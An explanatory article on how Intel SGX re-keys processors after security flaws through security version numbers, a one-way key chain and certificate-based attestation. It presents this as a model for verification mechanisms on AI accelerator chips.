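# Intel SGX TCB Recovery and Security Version Numbers as a Model for Re-keying Processors

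## What does it mean to re-key a processor already in use?

Trusted computing base (TCB) recovery is Intel's procedure for restoring the security of processors that its customers already own. It is part of Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that Intel announced with its sixth-generation Core chips in September 2015. SGX lets a program run in a region of memory that the rest of the machine cannot access, and it lets the processor prove to a remote party which program is running there. The proof depends on secret keys inside the chip. From 2018 on, researchers found several ways to extract those keys. Intel could not take back the chips, so it re-keyed them. Re-keying switches a chip already in use to new keys that an attacker who has its old keys cannot compute.

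Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* uses the term "re-key process" for Intel's management engine, a controller separate from the main processor cores. After a security update, the computer connects to Intel's servers and obtains a new key. TCB recoveries have become routine, and Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists number 21 in February 2026. That recovery covered only Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's protection for whole virtual machines, which shares SGX's infrastructure for remote attestation.

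Designers of controls on AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, now face the same problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include verification mechanisms on the chip itself. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rates signals sent to each chip, supplemented by inspections, as the most robust and feasible way to locate exported chips. Such a check works only if the right chip replies. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that current methods confirm this with keys stored on the chip, and that an adversary with physical access could extract those keys.

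### A chip that signs statements

Suppose a hospital wants to process patients' scans on a server it rents from a cloud company. In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas use confidential medical images to illustrate the general problem of running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains. The hospital can encrypt the scans before sending them, but the software on the server has to decrypt them to process them, and whoever runs a server can ordinarily read whatever its programs read.

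With SGX, the hospital can use an enclave, a protected region of a program that the processor shields from the operating system and the machine's owner. The code that decrypts the scans, processes them and encrypts the results runs inside the enclave, while the code that receives and stores encrypted files runs outside it. The hospital must give its decryption key only to the enclave, so it needs to verify remotely that the enclave is genuine.

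It has reason to doubt this. Enclave code is ordinary software, and as Anati (2018) explained in a lecture at the Technion, it will also run in an emulator, a program that imitates an SGX processor. The emulator's operator can watch everything that happens in it, but the emulator lacks the keys of a genuine chip.

Those keys make attestation possible. An attestation is a machine's signed statement about its hardware, its security version and the code it runs. While the enclave loads, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its contents, a short value that changes if the contents change. The hospital sends a random challenge so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. Intel's quoting enclave checks that the hash comes from an enclave on the same chip, then signs the statement with the attestation key, a private key that no other software on the machine should be able to read. The hospital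 checks the signature against a certificate in which the chip's maker declares that only trusted hardware holds this key. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the software the hospital expected, the hospital sends its secret over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The hospital is the relying party, the one that checks an attestation and decides whether to trust the machine.

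The attestation key depends on two root keys, which are secrets that Intel fuses into each SGX chip at manufacture. Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key so that it can recognise the chip later. Intel says it keeps no copy of the root sealing key, which the chip uses to derive the sealing keys that enclaves use to encrypt data for storage. Nobody can rewrite the fuses after the chip leaves the factory, so a chip that needs new keys has to get them using these two root keys.

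Now suppose that a flaw in the processor lets an administrator at the cloud company read the attestation key. The administrator runs the hospital's software in an emulator and signs the statement with the stolen key. The hash is correct, the challenge is fresh, and the signature and the maker's certificate are both valid, although what the certificate declares is no longer true. The hospital sends its decryption key, and the administrator reads the scans. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, presents an emulator of this kind, built as a research tool. It runs finished commercial enclaves on nearly any type of processor, and with extracted attestation keys it passes remote attestation.

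### The owner as adversary

Unlike most computer security, which protects a machine's owner from other people, SGX protects other people's secrets from the owner. In the threat model that van Schaik and colleagues describe, the only trusted components are the processor's hardware, its microcode and a few enclaves that Intel signs. All other software is untrusted, including the operating system, the hypervisor (which divides a server among virtual machines) and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer). One of their examples is PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on personal computers and keeps the discs' decryption keys in an enclave because the film studios do not want the computer's owner to have them.

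The assumption that the owner is the adversary holds for software attacks but only partly for physical ones. A machine's owner can open the case and insert a device between the processor and its memory, and researchers have recovered secrets that way. In October 2025, Intel (2025) repeated that it considers such attacks out of scope.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, microcode and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In its technical notes on SGX attestation, Intel divides the TCB by what it can still change after sale. Platform software can replace some components and firmware updates can replace others, but the processor's logic cannot be changed. The most important replaceable part is microcode, low-level code inside the processor that is signed by the vendor and implements the more complicated instructions. The processor reloads it at every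 start.

That arrangement is awkward because the owner is both the adversary and the person who installs the updates. Intel's signature prevents the owner from forging a microcode patch, but the owner can still ignore a patch or boot the machine later with an older one.

### Why a patch is not enough

Suppose Intel finds the flaw and publishes microcode that fixes it. The hospital cannot inspect the server in person and sees only its attestations. If these carry no version number, the hospital cannot tell a patched machine from an unpatched one.

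Adding a version number does not prevent forgery with an attestation key stolen before the patch. An administrator who copied the key can write any version into a forged statement, including the newest, and the signature will be valid. Installing the patch on the server prevents later thefts but does not disable the copied key, which is now on another computer.

Relying parties could block the stolen key if they knew which one it was, but a thief has no reason to reveal that. The flaw is also in every chip of the same design, so a careful relying party has to doubt every attestation key that has ever been on a machine with the flawed version, even if the machine's owner is honest. If it rejects all of these keys and nothing replaces them, SGX stops working on the entire product line. Honest machines therefore need new keys that the thief cannot also obtain.

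Recovery therefore has to accomplish three things:

- The maker must close the flaw. Otherwise the attacker extracts the next key in the same way as the last.
- The chip must get keys that the attacker lacks and cannot compute from the stolen ones.
- Relying parties must reject the old keys. Otherwise the attacker goes on signing with them, and the new ones are beside the point.

A machine's owner could install the patch, collect a new attestation key, then restart with the old microcode and use the old flaw to read the new key. To prevent this, the keys available to the chip must depend on the microcode version it has loaded, so that the new keys are inaccessible while the old microcode is running. The maker must also be sure that a request for a new key comes from the genuine chip. An attacker who had copied every secret in the chip could make an equally convincing request, so this kind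 of recovery works only if the flaw left at least one secret unexposed.

Re-keying also does not protect data retroactively. If the administrator has already read the scans, new keys will not make them confidential again, and anyone who stole a sealing key can still decrypt any file that an enclave encrypted with it.

All parties also need a common way to refer to the processor before and after the fix. SGX uses a security version number (SVN), which is attached to a component and raised only when its maker repairs a security flaw in it. The SVN is separate from the product version, so a product may go through several versions with different functions under a single SVN, as Anati, Gueron and colleagues point out in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, Intel's 2013 paper on the design. The processor's own SVN is the CPUSVN, a 128-bit value that represents the security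 version of the microcode and related firmware.

Version numbers let a relying party treat a machine as out of date, meaning that its security version has a known flaw that a later version fixes. This differs from revocation, which withdraws trust from a key or group of keys altogether. In 2018, Intel's attestation service had separate responses for the two cases, as Anati showed in the Technion lecture. The owner of an out-of-date machine can restore trust in it by installing the fix and registering again.

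### The argument for an updatable TCB

Intel had worked through this reasoning before it needed it. According to the programme of SysTEX's *1st Workshop on System Software for Trusted Execution* (2016), the opening keynote on 12 December was given by Ittai Anati, who had led the architecture team that built SGX into the sixth-generation Core. Foreshadow, the first attack to extract SGX's attestation keys, became public about twenty months later.

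Anati (2016) makes the case in *TEE* (short for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected regions such as enclaves) with an example based on an old email fraud. Suppose the Nigerian prince really does have millions to give away and needs a small transfer fee. A prudent recipient routes the deal through brokerage software in an enclave, has an auditor examine that software, and asks for an attestation. Ideally, the recipient pays nothing until the audit is over. In practice, a small first payment falls due during the audit, while the recipient is still exposed to any faults the auditor hasn't found. Before paying the rest, the recipient wants assurance that all the fixes are in place.

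Anati then applied the same idea to the platform underneath the software. Engineers should be able to patch vulnerabilities in software and firmware securely in the field. They cannot repair hardware there, but a firmware update such as new microcode can overcome many hardware faults. Anati concluded that a system is more robust when more of its TCB can be updated.

An updatable TCB goes against the intuition that the best foundation for trust is one nobody can alter. Whoever controls the vendor's signing key can change the TCB for the worse, and every relying party has to keep trusting the vendor for as long as the chip is in service. But a flaw in a TCB that nobody can update is permanent. For a chip as complicated as a modern processor, Anati's choice of an updatable TCB looks right, though the claim about hardware faults covers only "many" of them, so some may be impossible to fix with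 an update.

The rest of the talk covered keys and attestation. After an update, the attestation has to reflect the new TCB, so every updatable component carries an SVN and the attestation includes these SVNs. A higher SVN for the processor's firmware also yields new sealing and provisioning keys, which the chip derives from its root keys with a one-way function. Updated microcode can still compute the older sealing keys, which it needs to open data that enclaves stored before the update, but older microcode cannot compute the newer keys. Finally, the machine has to register a new attestation key with Intel's provisioning server, so recovery requires a network connection as well as a patch. Three years earlier, in the 2013 paper, Anati and colleagues had already written that an attestation key should belong to one particular TCB and that a microcode update should bring a replacement.

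Rejection of the old keys received the least attention in 2016. The design gives relying parties the information they need to refuse an unpatched machine, but leaves the refusal to them. In a Technion lecture in October 2018, after Foreshadow became public, Anati showed timelines with two dangerous intervals. The first was the window of exposure to the bug, and the second was a "potential denial of service", when a fix exists but a machine has not completed the update and relying parties may turn it away. The second interval continues after the patch is installed, until the machine registers its new key, because third parties cannot tell before then that it is up to date.

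Intel now advises relying parties to consider a grace period between the publication of a fix and the date when unpatched machines count as out of date. It warns that without one, a recovery could cut off a large percentage of a service's users at once.

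## How does a security version number give a chip new keys?

SGX derives every enclave key from two root keys in the chip's fuses. These root keys never change, and a TCB recovery adds no new secret to the chip. The processor computes a key each time an enclave requests one, and it includes the SVN of its microcode in the calculation. When an update raises that number, the calculation gives a different key.

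The calculation must also prevent old microcode from obtaining a newer version's keys, because the owner can reload the old microcode at any restart.

### The two root keys

Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key, according to heise online's German news report *Intel encryption technology SGX*. Older documents are confusing because Intel used "seal key" and "provisioning key" both for the secrets in the fuses and for the keys the chip derives from them. Costan and Devadas pieced together an account from Intel's manual, conference papers, a tutorial and patents, and call it the only reading that fits everything in the manual.

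In that account, Intel generates the root provisioning key in its own facility, while the chip generates the root sealing key internally. A thief who copied Intel's key database therefore could not compute the keys that enclaves use to encrypt their data. Intel (2015), a tutorial on SGX, confirms the claim about the provisioning key.

Enclaves cannot read either root key. They see only what the processor derives from them.

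### How an enclave asks for a key

An enclave obtains a key with a processor instruction called EGETKEY. It fills in a short request that states which type of key it wants and for which versions. The processor adds facts about the enclave from its own records, so an enclave cannot obtain another's keys by lying about what it is. The main inputs are:

- The key type, for example a sealing key.
- The processor's CPUSVN.
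- The enclave's own SVN, a 16-bit integer that its developer sets.
- The enclave's identity. This can be the hash of its contents, or the developer's signing key together with a product number.
- An owner value, which Intel calls OwnerEpoch. The computer's firmware stores this 128-bit secret, and the owner can change it before selling the machine so that the buyer cannot open data left behind.

The request can also include a 256-bit random number, which lets an enclave obtain many different keys of the same type. The processor always mixes into each key whether the enclave is running in debug mode, where outsiders can inspect and change it, so a debug copy never gets the released version's keys.

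The last step combines all of this into a 128-bit key:

key = AES-CMAC(master key; key type, CPUSVN, enclave SVN, identity, owner value, other inputs)

AES is a standard encryption algorithm, and CMAC uses it to compute a short tag from a secret key and a message of any length. Here the message consists of the inputs, and the tag becomes the new key. The same inputs always give the same tag, so the enclave can get its key back after a restart without the chip storing it. Changing any input gives a tag that looks unrelated, and nobody can predict it without the master key.

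Intel's manual lists the inputs but not the algorithm. Costan and Devadas took AES-CMAC from Intel's patents, and they warn that patents describe early versions of a design, which may differ from what Intel shipped. They write that the chip computes the master key from the root provisioning key through a series of "largely undocumented" transformations. The chip uses the root sealing key only at the last step, as part of the message.

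### Which keys depend on the version

EGETKEY supplies five types of key. The table combines the derivation rules in Intel's *SGX Instruction References* with the analysis by Costan and Devadas, which is the source for the last column. "Requested" means the enclave specifies a version, within limits, and "optional" means the enclave can include or omit the input.

| Key | Purpose | CPUSVN | Enclave SVN | Hash of contents | Developer's signing key | Owner value | Root sealing key |
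|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Encrypts an enclave's stored data | Requested | Requested | Optional | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Report | Lets one enclave prove its identity to another on the same chip | Current only | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launch | Authenticates the tokens that allow enclaves to start | Requested | Requested | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provisioning | Proves to Intel that the chip is genuine and which version it runs | Requested | Requested | No | Yes | No | No |
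| Provisioning sealing | Encrypts the attestation key for storage | Requested | Requested | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All five keys in the table depend on the CPUSVN, so a microcode fix that raises it changes all of them. The report key always uses the current CPUSVN, so once it rises, enclaves reject any report that another enclave on the chip made before the update.

The processor derives the provisioning key without the root sealing key or the owner value, because Intel has to compute the same key from its database and knows neither of them. Since the owner value is left out, the key stays the same when the machine changes owners. Only enclaves with a special permission can request it, since any enclave could otherwise use it to track a machine from one owner to the next.

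The attestation key is missing from the table because EGETKEY does not derive it. Software on the machine generates the key, registers it with Intel, and stores it on disk in a file encrypted with the provisioning sealing key. The microcode version controls who can decrypt that file, and therefore who can use the attestation key.

Changing the owner value also gives a machine new sealing keys, and Anati and colleagues note that an owner who lends out a machine can restore the old value afterwards to recover the data. But this can't replace TCB recovery, because it leaves the flaw and the provisioning key unchanged and gives a relying party no evidence that the machine is safer.

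### The current version or lower

When an enclave requests a key for a specific version, it may choose the current version or an earlier one. If it requests a later version, EGETKEY returns an error code and no key.

The enclave's own SVN is an ordinary integer, so the rule is easy to apply. An enclave with SVN 5 can get the keys for SVNs 5 and below, but not for 6. The SVN is 16 bits long, so it has 65,536 possible values, which is plenty if the developer raises it only after a security fix. Costan and Devadas point out that a large team could use them all up if it mistakenly assigned a new SVN to every build.

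In its current developer's manual, Intel (2026) warns that the CPUSVN is not an integer, that software cannot compare two CPUSVNs mathematically, and that many 128-bit values are not valid CPUSVNs. The CPUSVN reflects the microcode and several authenticated code modules, which are signed programs that the processor checks before running. Anati gave Boot Guard, BIOS Guard and SINIT as examples of these modules, all of which help to start the computer or protect its firmware. According to a patent that Costan and Devadas examined, the CPUSVN is a row of small integers, one for each component.

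A chip can use the keys of an earlier CPUSVN only if every component is at the same version as before or a higher one. Suppose there are two components, microcode and one module, and an enclave encrypted a file when both were at version 2. If the machine later runs microcode 3 and module 2, the enclave can open the file. If it runs microcode 3 and module 1, the enclave cannot, because the module has gone back to a version with a known flaw. Comparing the version pairs as single integers would wrongly allow access in the second case, since 31 is greater than 22.

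Some pairs of CPUSVNs therefore have no order. A machine with microcode 3 and module 1 cannot use the keys of the state with microcode 2 and module 2, and a machine in that state cannot use the keys of the first. An enclave therefore cannot work out an old CPUSVN or count down to it. It has to get the current value from the processor when it encrypts a file, store that value with the file, and present it when it needs the key again.

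### Why checking the request is not enough

The rule described so far is a check that microcode performs, but the microcode itself may be broken. In a toy example with four microcode versions, version 2 has a flaw that lets an attacker read every secret the microcode can read, and version 3 fixes it.

Suppose the designers choose the obvious method and compute each version's key directly from a root secret R and the version number v:

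key for version v = F(R, v)

Here F is a one-way function, which means that anyone can compute its output from the inputs, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. The microcode must hold R to compute F. Under the rule, version 2 will refuse a request for version 3's key, but an attacker who uses the flaw to read R can compute F(R, 3) on his own computer. He can also compute F(R, 4) before anyone has written version 4.

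When the machine's owner installs version 3, the chip changes to a key that the attacker already has. The same will happen after every later update, so one serious flaw in an early version permanently prevents updates from giving that chip a key the attacker lacks. F being one-way doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to reverse it.

### The one-way chain

Intel solved this by arranging the keys in a chain. Intel's 2015 tutorial gives the goal as "Calculate older keys from newer keys, but not reverse." The chip starts with the key for the highest version that the design allows. It then applies a one-way function repeatedly, and each application gives the key for the next lower version. The number of applications is the highest possible SVN minus the current SVN.

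With four versions and a one-way function P, the chain looks like this:

- K4 = R
- K3 = P(K4)
- K2 = P(K3)
- K1 = P(K2)

A new chip with version 1 applies P three times to get K1. After an update to version 2, it applies P only twice and gets K2. Each security fix gives the chip a key one step closer to the start of the chain.

| Microcode version loaded | Times the chip applies P | Key the microcode receives | Keys it can compute | Keys out of reach |
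|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | K1 | K1 | K2, K3, K4 |
| 2 | 2 | K2 | K2, K1 | K3, K4 |
| 3 | 1 | K3 | K3, K2, K1 | K4 |
| 4 | 0 | K4 | K4, K3, K2, K1 | None |

An attacker who breaks version 2 now gets K2 and can apply P to it to get K1. To get K3, he would have to find the value that P turned into K2. Intel's slide describes P as a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and a fixed text and produces output that looks random. The secret key at each step is the previous link in the chain. If P is AES-CMAC with 128-bit keys, as in the last step of EGETKEY, the attacker knows the text and the output but has to guess the key from about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities.

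After the update to version 3, the chip uses K3, which the attacker does not have. A program that holds K3 can still compute K2 to open old files. The rule about current and lower versions no longer depends on microcode to enforce it, because microcode that fails to enforce it still lacks the higher keys.

The chain works only if the microcode can never read R. Some part of the chip that an update cannot alter has to read the fuses, apply P the right number of times, pass the result to the microcode, and block access to the fuses until the next restart. If version 2 could read R directly, the attacker could compute the whole chain and would be no worse off than before. The tutorial describes the loop and the number of repetitions but doesn't identify the component that runs the loop.

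Keeping R away from the microcode would have been enough to fix the simpler method. If protected hardware computed F(R, 2) and gave version 2 only that key, the attacker could not compute F(R, 3). But version 3 could not open files from version 2 unless the hardware also gave it a separate key for each earlier version. With the chain, version 3 needs only a single value to derive all the earlier keys.

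The drawback is that the chain ends. In the example, version 4 uses R itself, so there can be no version 5, and anyone who breaks version 4 has every key the chip can ever derive this way. Designers have to set the number of possible recoveries before they manufacture the chip, which is one more reason to raise an SVN only for security fixes.

### How certain this account is

The evidence for the chain is good but not complete. Intel presented it in June 2015, shortly before the first SGX processors went on sale, in slides warning that the products were still in the design phase. The one-way function in Anati's 2016 talk fits the same design. Intel's 2026 manual also describes the behaviour such a chain would produce, in which software can get the keys of earlier versions after an upgrade, but not those of later ones.

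It is less clear how the chip handles several components at once. The slide shows a chain for one number, but the CPUSVN contains several. Another diagram in the tutorial uses the plurals "Key Recovery Transformations" and "Current Security Versions", which suggests that the chip repeats the procedure for more than one component. How it combines the results is part of the process that Costan and Devadas called largely undocumented.

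If their account of the last step is right, the two root keys protect against different attackers. The chain turns the root provisioning key into a different master key for each version, so an attacker with old microcode can't get new keys. The root sealing key is the same in every version and keeps Intel, or a thief who has Intel's database, from computing the keys that protect enclaves' data. A flaw that exposed only the root sealing key would remove this second protection, but an attacker would still need the new master key to compute new sealing keys.

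### What happens when an owner reloads old microcode

Intel's designers expected owners to go back to earlier microcode. In the 2015 tutorial, the attacker controls the operating system and can choose which of Intel's signed and released patches the machine installs. One of the security objectives is to prevent an attacker from using a compromised TCB to reach the secrets of a newer one.

In the hospital example, the cloud company has installed version 3 on the rented server, and the server has registered a new attestation key. The server's administrator wants to steal that key, so he restarts the server with version 2, where his attack still works. The attestation key is on the disk, but the server encrypted it with the provisioning sealing key for version 3. Under version 2, the chip can derive provisioning sealing keys only for versions 1 and 2, so the administrator cannot decrypt the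 attestation key even though he has complete control of the machine.

SGX does not stop a server's owner from going back to the old version 2 microcode. He can still use the attestation key that the server registered when it first ran version 2, or use the version 2 provisioning key to ask Intel for another one. Either key belongs to version 2, and Intel's certificates tie each key to its version, so a hospital that checks the certificates will see that the server is out of date.

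The administrator might instead try starting the server with up-to-date firmware, letting SGX record the high version numbers, and then loading an old code module that has a flaw. To prevent this, Intel has the BIOS specify a minimum SGX version for code modules. The processor locks this value the first time an SGX instruction succeeds, and from then on it will not launch a module with a lower version.

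The processor also records its microcode version before the first use of SGX, so an update loaded later used to affect attestation only after the next restart. Intel has since added an instruction that can refresh the record without a restart.

### What happens to data from before the update

If the processor could not compute old keys, every security fix would make all the data that enclaves had stored on the machine unreadable, and each enclave would have to get its secrets from its service provider again.

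Suppose the hospital's enclave stored the decryption key for the scans in an encrypted file while the server ran version 2. After the update to version 3, the enclave reads the old CPUSVN it saved with the file and uses EGETKEY to get the matching sealing key. It decrypts the file, gets the sealing key for the current version, and re-encrypts the contents with it. If the administrator then goes back to version 2, the enclave cannot decrypt the new file.

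That last point also affects honest operators. If a company withdraws a faulty update, its enclaves cannot read anything they encrypted while the update was installed until the company reinstalls the newer version. An enclave can avoid this by encrypting under an earlier version, because Anati and colleagues let the enclave choose the minimum version, but the data then remains exposed to the earlier version's flaws.

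Re-encrypting a file protects only the new copy. An administrator who stole the version 2 sealing key can still open any old copy he saved and get the hospital's decryption key from it. The hospital has to replace that key and encrypt its scans with the new one.

Anati and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an enclave stores a login credential and its developer then finds a vulnerability in the enclave. The service provider can revoke the credential and issue another, but access to the old one would still be harmful. They suggest tying the sealing key for such data to the exact hash of the enclave's contents. The repaired enclave has a different hash, so it cannot open the old file and must request a new credential. This helps only when the developer changes the enclave. A microcode update does not change the hash, so the same enclave can still request the older key.

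A stolen sealing key also lets its holder write files as well as read them. The administrator could make a file that appears to have been encrypted by the enclave under version 2 and put a decryption key he chose inside. The updated enclave would accept the file as genuine. Even without a stolen key, an operating system can give an enclave an old copy of one of the enclave's files because, as Costan and Devadas observe, this kind of encryption does not prove that data is recent. To check that, an enclave needs something else, such as a counter that only goes up.

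Moving old files to new keys is reasonable when there is little chance that anyone exploited the flaw. If a sealing key may have leaked, it is safer for the enclave to discard the old files, prove to the service provider that it now runs on the repaired version, and receive new secrets.

### Keys that existed from the start

Because the root keys stay the same, the factory determines every key on the chain before the chip is sold. An update only gives the microcode access to K3, which the chip could have computed from the start.

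Intel keeps a copy of each chip's root provisioning key, so it can compute the chip's provisioning key for any version without contacting the chip, and can recognise a machine that has moved to a new version. But an attacker who extracted the root provisioning key from a chip could also compute that chip's provisioning key for any version, including those Intel has not yet released.

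## How does a remote party learn which versions to trust?

Unlike Intel, the hospital has no copy of the chip's root provisioning key. When it receives an attestation from its rented server, it depends on Intel to learn whether the chip is genuine and whether the chip's security version has a known flaw.

Intel has built two systems for telling a remote party which versions to trust. In the first, the hospital sent each attestation to an Intel server, which checked it and returned the result. Intel shut down that server in April 2025. In the second, now the only one, Intel publishes certificates and signed lists of security versions, and the hospital uses them to check attestations itself.

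### Anonymous signatures

The first system used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme older than SGX. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) describes the problem EPID addresses, which is how a device such as a processor or graphics chip can prove that a certified manufacturer made it. Giving every chip its own key pair and certificate would solve this, but any website that checked the certificate could then recognise the machine the next time, and websites could pool their records to track it.

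EPID is a group signature scheme. Each chip has its own private key, but all chips in a group share one public key. A valid signature proves that a chip in the group made it, without revealing which one. Intel designed its attestation service around EPID to protect users' privacy, according to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018).

### How a chip joined a group

Intel's 2013 paper on attestation did not explain how the attestation key reached the machine. Intel filled that gap with a companion white paper, which Firmware Security's *Intel SGX* (2016) announced in March 2016. Anati outlined the procedure in his talk that December:

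1. An Intel enclave called the provisioning certification enclave signs a certificate for the chip, using a key that the chip derives for its current version.
2. A second Intel enclave, the provisioning enclave, presents this certificate to Intel's provisioning server.
3. The server validates the certificate. It can do this because Intel's factory supplied it with the device's keys.
4. The provisioning enclave and the server run a protocol called a blind join. The enclave ends up with a private attestation key that belongs to a group, and Intel never sees that key.
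5. The provisioning server passes the public key to the attestation server, which will check the chip's signatures from then on.

The key in step 1 depends on the version, so a chip that passed step 3 also proved which version it was running. Intel could then place it in a group for that version. Intel states this explicitly for its management engine, where firmware with a higher SVN changes the machine's EPID group.

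Grouping attestation keys by version let a remote party detect forged version numbers. If the administrator had stolen an attestation key while the hospital's server ran microcode version 2, he could have claimed version 3, but his signature would have been valid only for the version 2 group. To get a key in the version 3 group, he would have had to pass step 3 with a version 3 key, which the old microcode could not derive.

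### Checking with Intel's server

To use the service, the hospital had to register with Intel as a service provider. Intel charged no fee but required a commercial licence for any application in production. Intel's manual for the service describes the exchange that followed. The hospital downloaded a revocation list for the server's group and sent it to the server. The server returned a signed statement, which Intel calls a quote. The hospital forwarded the quote to Intel and received a signed report containing a status. Intel checked only the platform, so the hospital still had to compare the enclave's hash with the one it expected.

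Revocation was awkward, since EPID conceals which chip made a signature and Intel could not simply publish a list of bad chips. It kept three kinds of list instead:

- The private key revocation list contained attestation keys that had leaked. Anyone who has a private key can test whether it made a particular signature, so Intel's server could reject signatures made with these keys.
- The signature revocation list contained signatures that Intel distrusted although it did not know the keys behind them. Each machine had to prove that its own key had made none of them, which is why the hospital sent this list to the server in advance.
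- The group revocation list contained whole groups. A chip in one of these groups failed the check whether or not anyone had stolen its key.

The lists of revoked keys and signatures could not stop a key thief whose forgeries nobody noticed, and revoking the whole group would also have cut off its honest members.

Service providers could make a stolen key easier to detect by choosing "linkable" signatures when they registered. These include a pseudonym that is the same whenever the same key signs for that provider, so the provider could notice if one supposed server appeared in many places at once. With unlinkable signatures, forgeries made with one stolen key could pass as signatures from many different machines.

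The usual response to an unpatched machine was GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. Intel defined it to mean that the signature was valid but the TCB was outdated, and that Intel had not identified the platform as compromised and so had not revoked it. The service provider had to decide whether to trust the platform. Intel's reply listed the relevant security advisories by number and included a block of data that the provider could forward to the machine so its software could work out what needed attention.

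Although Intel had no evidence against the particular chip, a thief using a copied version 2 key would have received the same GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE response as an honest owner who had missed a patch. When a flaw lets owners read attestation keys, that status is a reason to refuse the machine.

### Why Intel closed the service

Intel's *End of Life Announcement* notified users that the service would close. Intel restricted access to the test version from 29 September 2024 and shut down every version on 2 April 2025. Intel explained that many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes, while newer products supported only the replacement. It preferred to focus its effort on the newer products and did not cite a security flaw.

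The closure ended remote attestation for older chips that can use only EPID. SGX machines encrypted the EPID signature in each quote, so a relying party could not verify it without Intel. Intel now lists only certificate-based remote attestation as supported for SGX. EPID-only chips still have their root keys and can still encrypt files, but no microcode update can restore the service that verified their quotes.

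### Certificates instead of a server

The replacement is Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which Intel had introduced by December 2018, more than six years before it closed the EPID service. Intel's guide to DCAP lists the limitations that led to it. Many organisations run machines that cannot reach the internet during operation. Some are reluctant to leave trust decisions to an outside company, and peer-to-peer systems work better without a single point of verification. The guide also mentions environments whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy. A data-centre operator, for example, may want to know which of its machines has replied.

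DCAP uses what Intel calls classical public-key algorithms, such as ECDSA, a widely used digital signature algorithm. The central key is the provisioning certification key (PCK), a signing key specific to one chip at one TCB version, so it changes when the chip's TCB version changes. Intel says only enclaves it has signed can use the PCK.

A chain of signatures connects the hospital's attestation to Intel:

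1. The quoting enclave on the server signs the attestation with its attestation key.
2. The provisioning certification enclave uses the PCK to sign a statement that this attestation key was created on genuine hardware.
3. An Intel certificate vouches for the PCK.
4. An intermediate Intel certificate vouches for the PCK certificate, and Intel's root certificate vouches for the intermediate one.

The machine no longer has to register its attestation key with Intel, because the PCK certifies it locally. The hospital needs only Intel's root certificate and some files it can download in advance. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, an application's availability then depends less on external services and live internet access.

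Intel (2020) specifies that a PCK certificate contains the CPUSVN, which software cannot compare directly, and the SVNs of 16 components as ordinary integers, which it can. The certificate also contains the SVN of the provisioning certification enclave, a code for the processor family, and a platform identifier that stays the same when the version changes. Anyone who sees two certificates from the same machine can therefore link them, so DCAP lacks the anonymity that EPID was designed to provide.

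### How Intel certifies a key it has never received

Normally, the owner of a new key pair keeps the private key and sends the public key to a certificate authority, which must check that the request is genuine. Intel can skip this exchange for a server with a single processor, because both Intel and the chip can derive the PCK from the root provisioning key. The chip signs with the private key for its current version, and Intel puts the matching public key in a certificate.

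A data centre can download certificates for all the TCB levels that Intel has configured for a machine, including levels the machine has not reached. This is harmless because a server running version 2 cannot derive the version 3 PCK private key, and the version 3 certificate is useless without it. Anyone may hold the certificate, but a machine proves that it has the fix by signing with that key.

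Intel's documentation for its certification service describes an extra step for servers with several processors. The processors establish a common set of platform root keys and send them to Intel in a file called a platform manifest. Intel checks that the file comes from genuine processors that it has not revoked, and derives the public half of the PCK from the keys. Intel then either stores the platform keys or discards them immediately, depending on which registration method the owner chose. If Intel discards them, the owner has to submit an updated manifest after a TCB recovery, because Intel cannot compute the next PCK without one. If the owner doesn't submit it, the request for a certificate fails.

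Storing the root keys makes recovery easier, but anyone who steals them can derive the private half of a PCK as well as the public half. Discarding them reduces that risk but gives the owner one more task in every recovery.

A PCK certificate is valid for about seven years. If researchers find a flaw in version 2 a year after Intel issues the certificate, the certificate still has about six years left and every signature above it still verifies. A relying party that checked only the signatures would keep accepting version 2 for those six years, so it also needs a more frequently updated source that lists which versions have known flaws.

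### The list of versions

A remote party learns which versions to trust from TCB Info, a signed file that Intel publishes for each processor family. It lists the TCB levels that Intel supports, from newest to oldest. Each level has a minimum SVN for each of the 16 components and for the provisioning certification enclave, as well as a date and a status.

The procedure that Intel prescribes for finding a machine's status is short:

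1. Read the processor family from the PCK certificate and get the TCB Info for that family.
2. Start with the first level on the list.
3. Compare each of the 16 component SVNs in the certificate with the minimum for that level. If any is lower, go to the next level and repeat this step.
4. Compare the SVN of the provisioning certification enclave in the same way. If it is lower, go to the next level and return to step 3.
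5. If every number is equal or higher, take the status of this level and stop.
6. If the machine meets none of the levels, Intel does not support its version.

The following example continues the hospital's case, in which microcode version 3 fixes a flaw in version 2. It uses invented numbers and reduces the 16 components to two, the microcode and one start-up module. "PCE" stands for the provisioning certification enclave.

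| Level | Microcode | Module | PCE | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 11 | March 2026 | UpToDate |
| B | 2 | 2 | 11 | June 2025 | OutOfDate |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | January 2023 | OutOfDate |

The patched server has microcode 3, module 2 and PCE 11. Each number meets the minimum for level A, so the hospital stops there and reads UpToDate.

The unpatched server has microcode 2, module 2 and PCE 11. It fails level A, because 2 is less than 3. It meets all three minimums for level B, so its status is OutOfDate.

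| Server | Microcode | Module | PCE | First level it meets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 3 | 2 | 11 | A | UpToDate |
| Unpatched | 2 | 2 | 11 | B | OutOfDate |
| New microcode, old module | 3 | 1 | 11 | C | OutOfDate |
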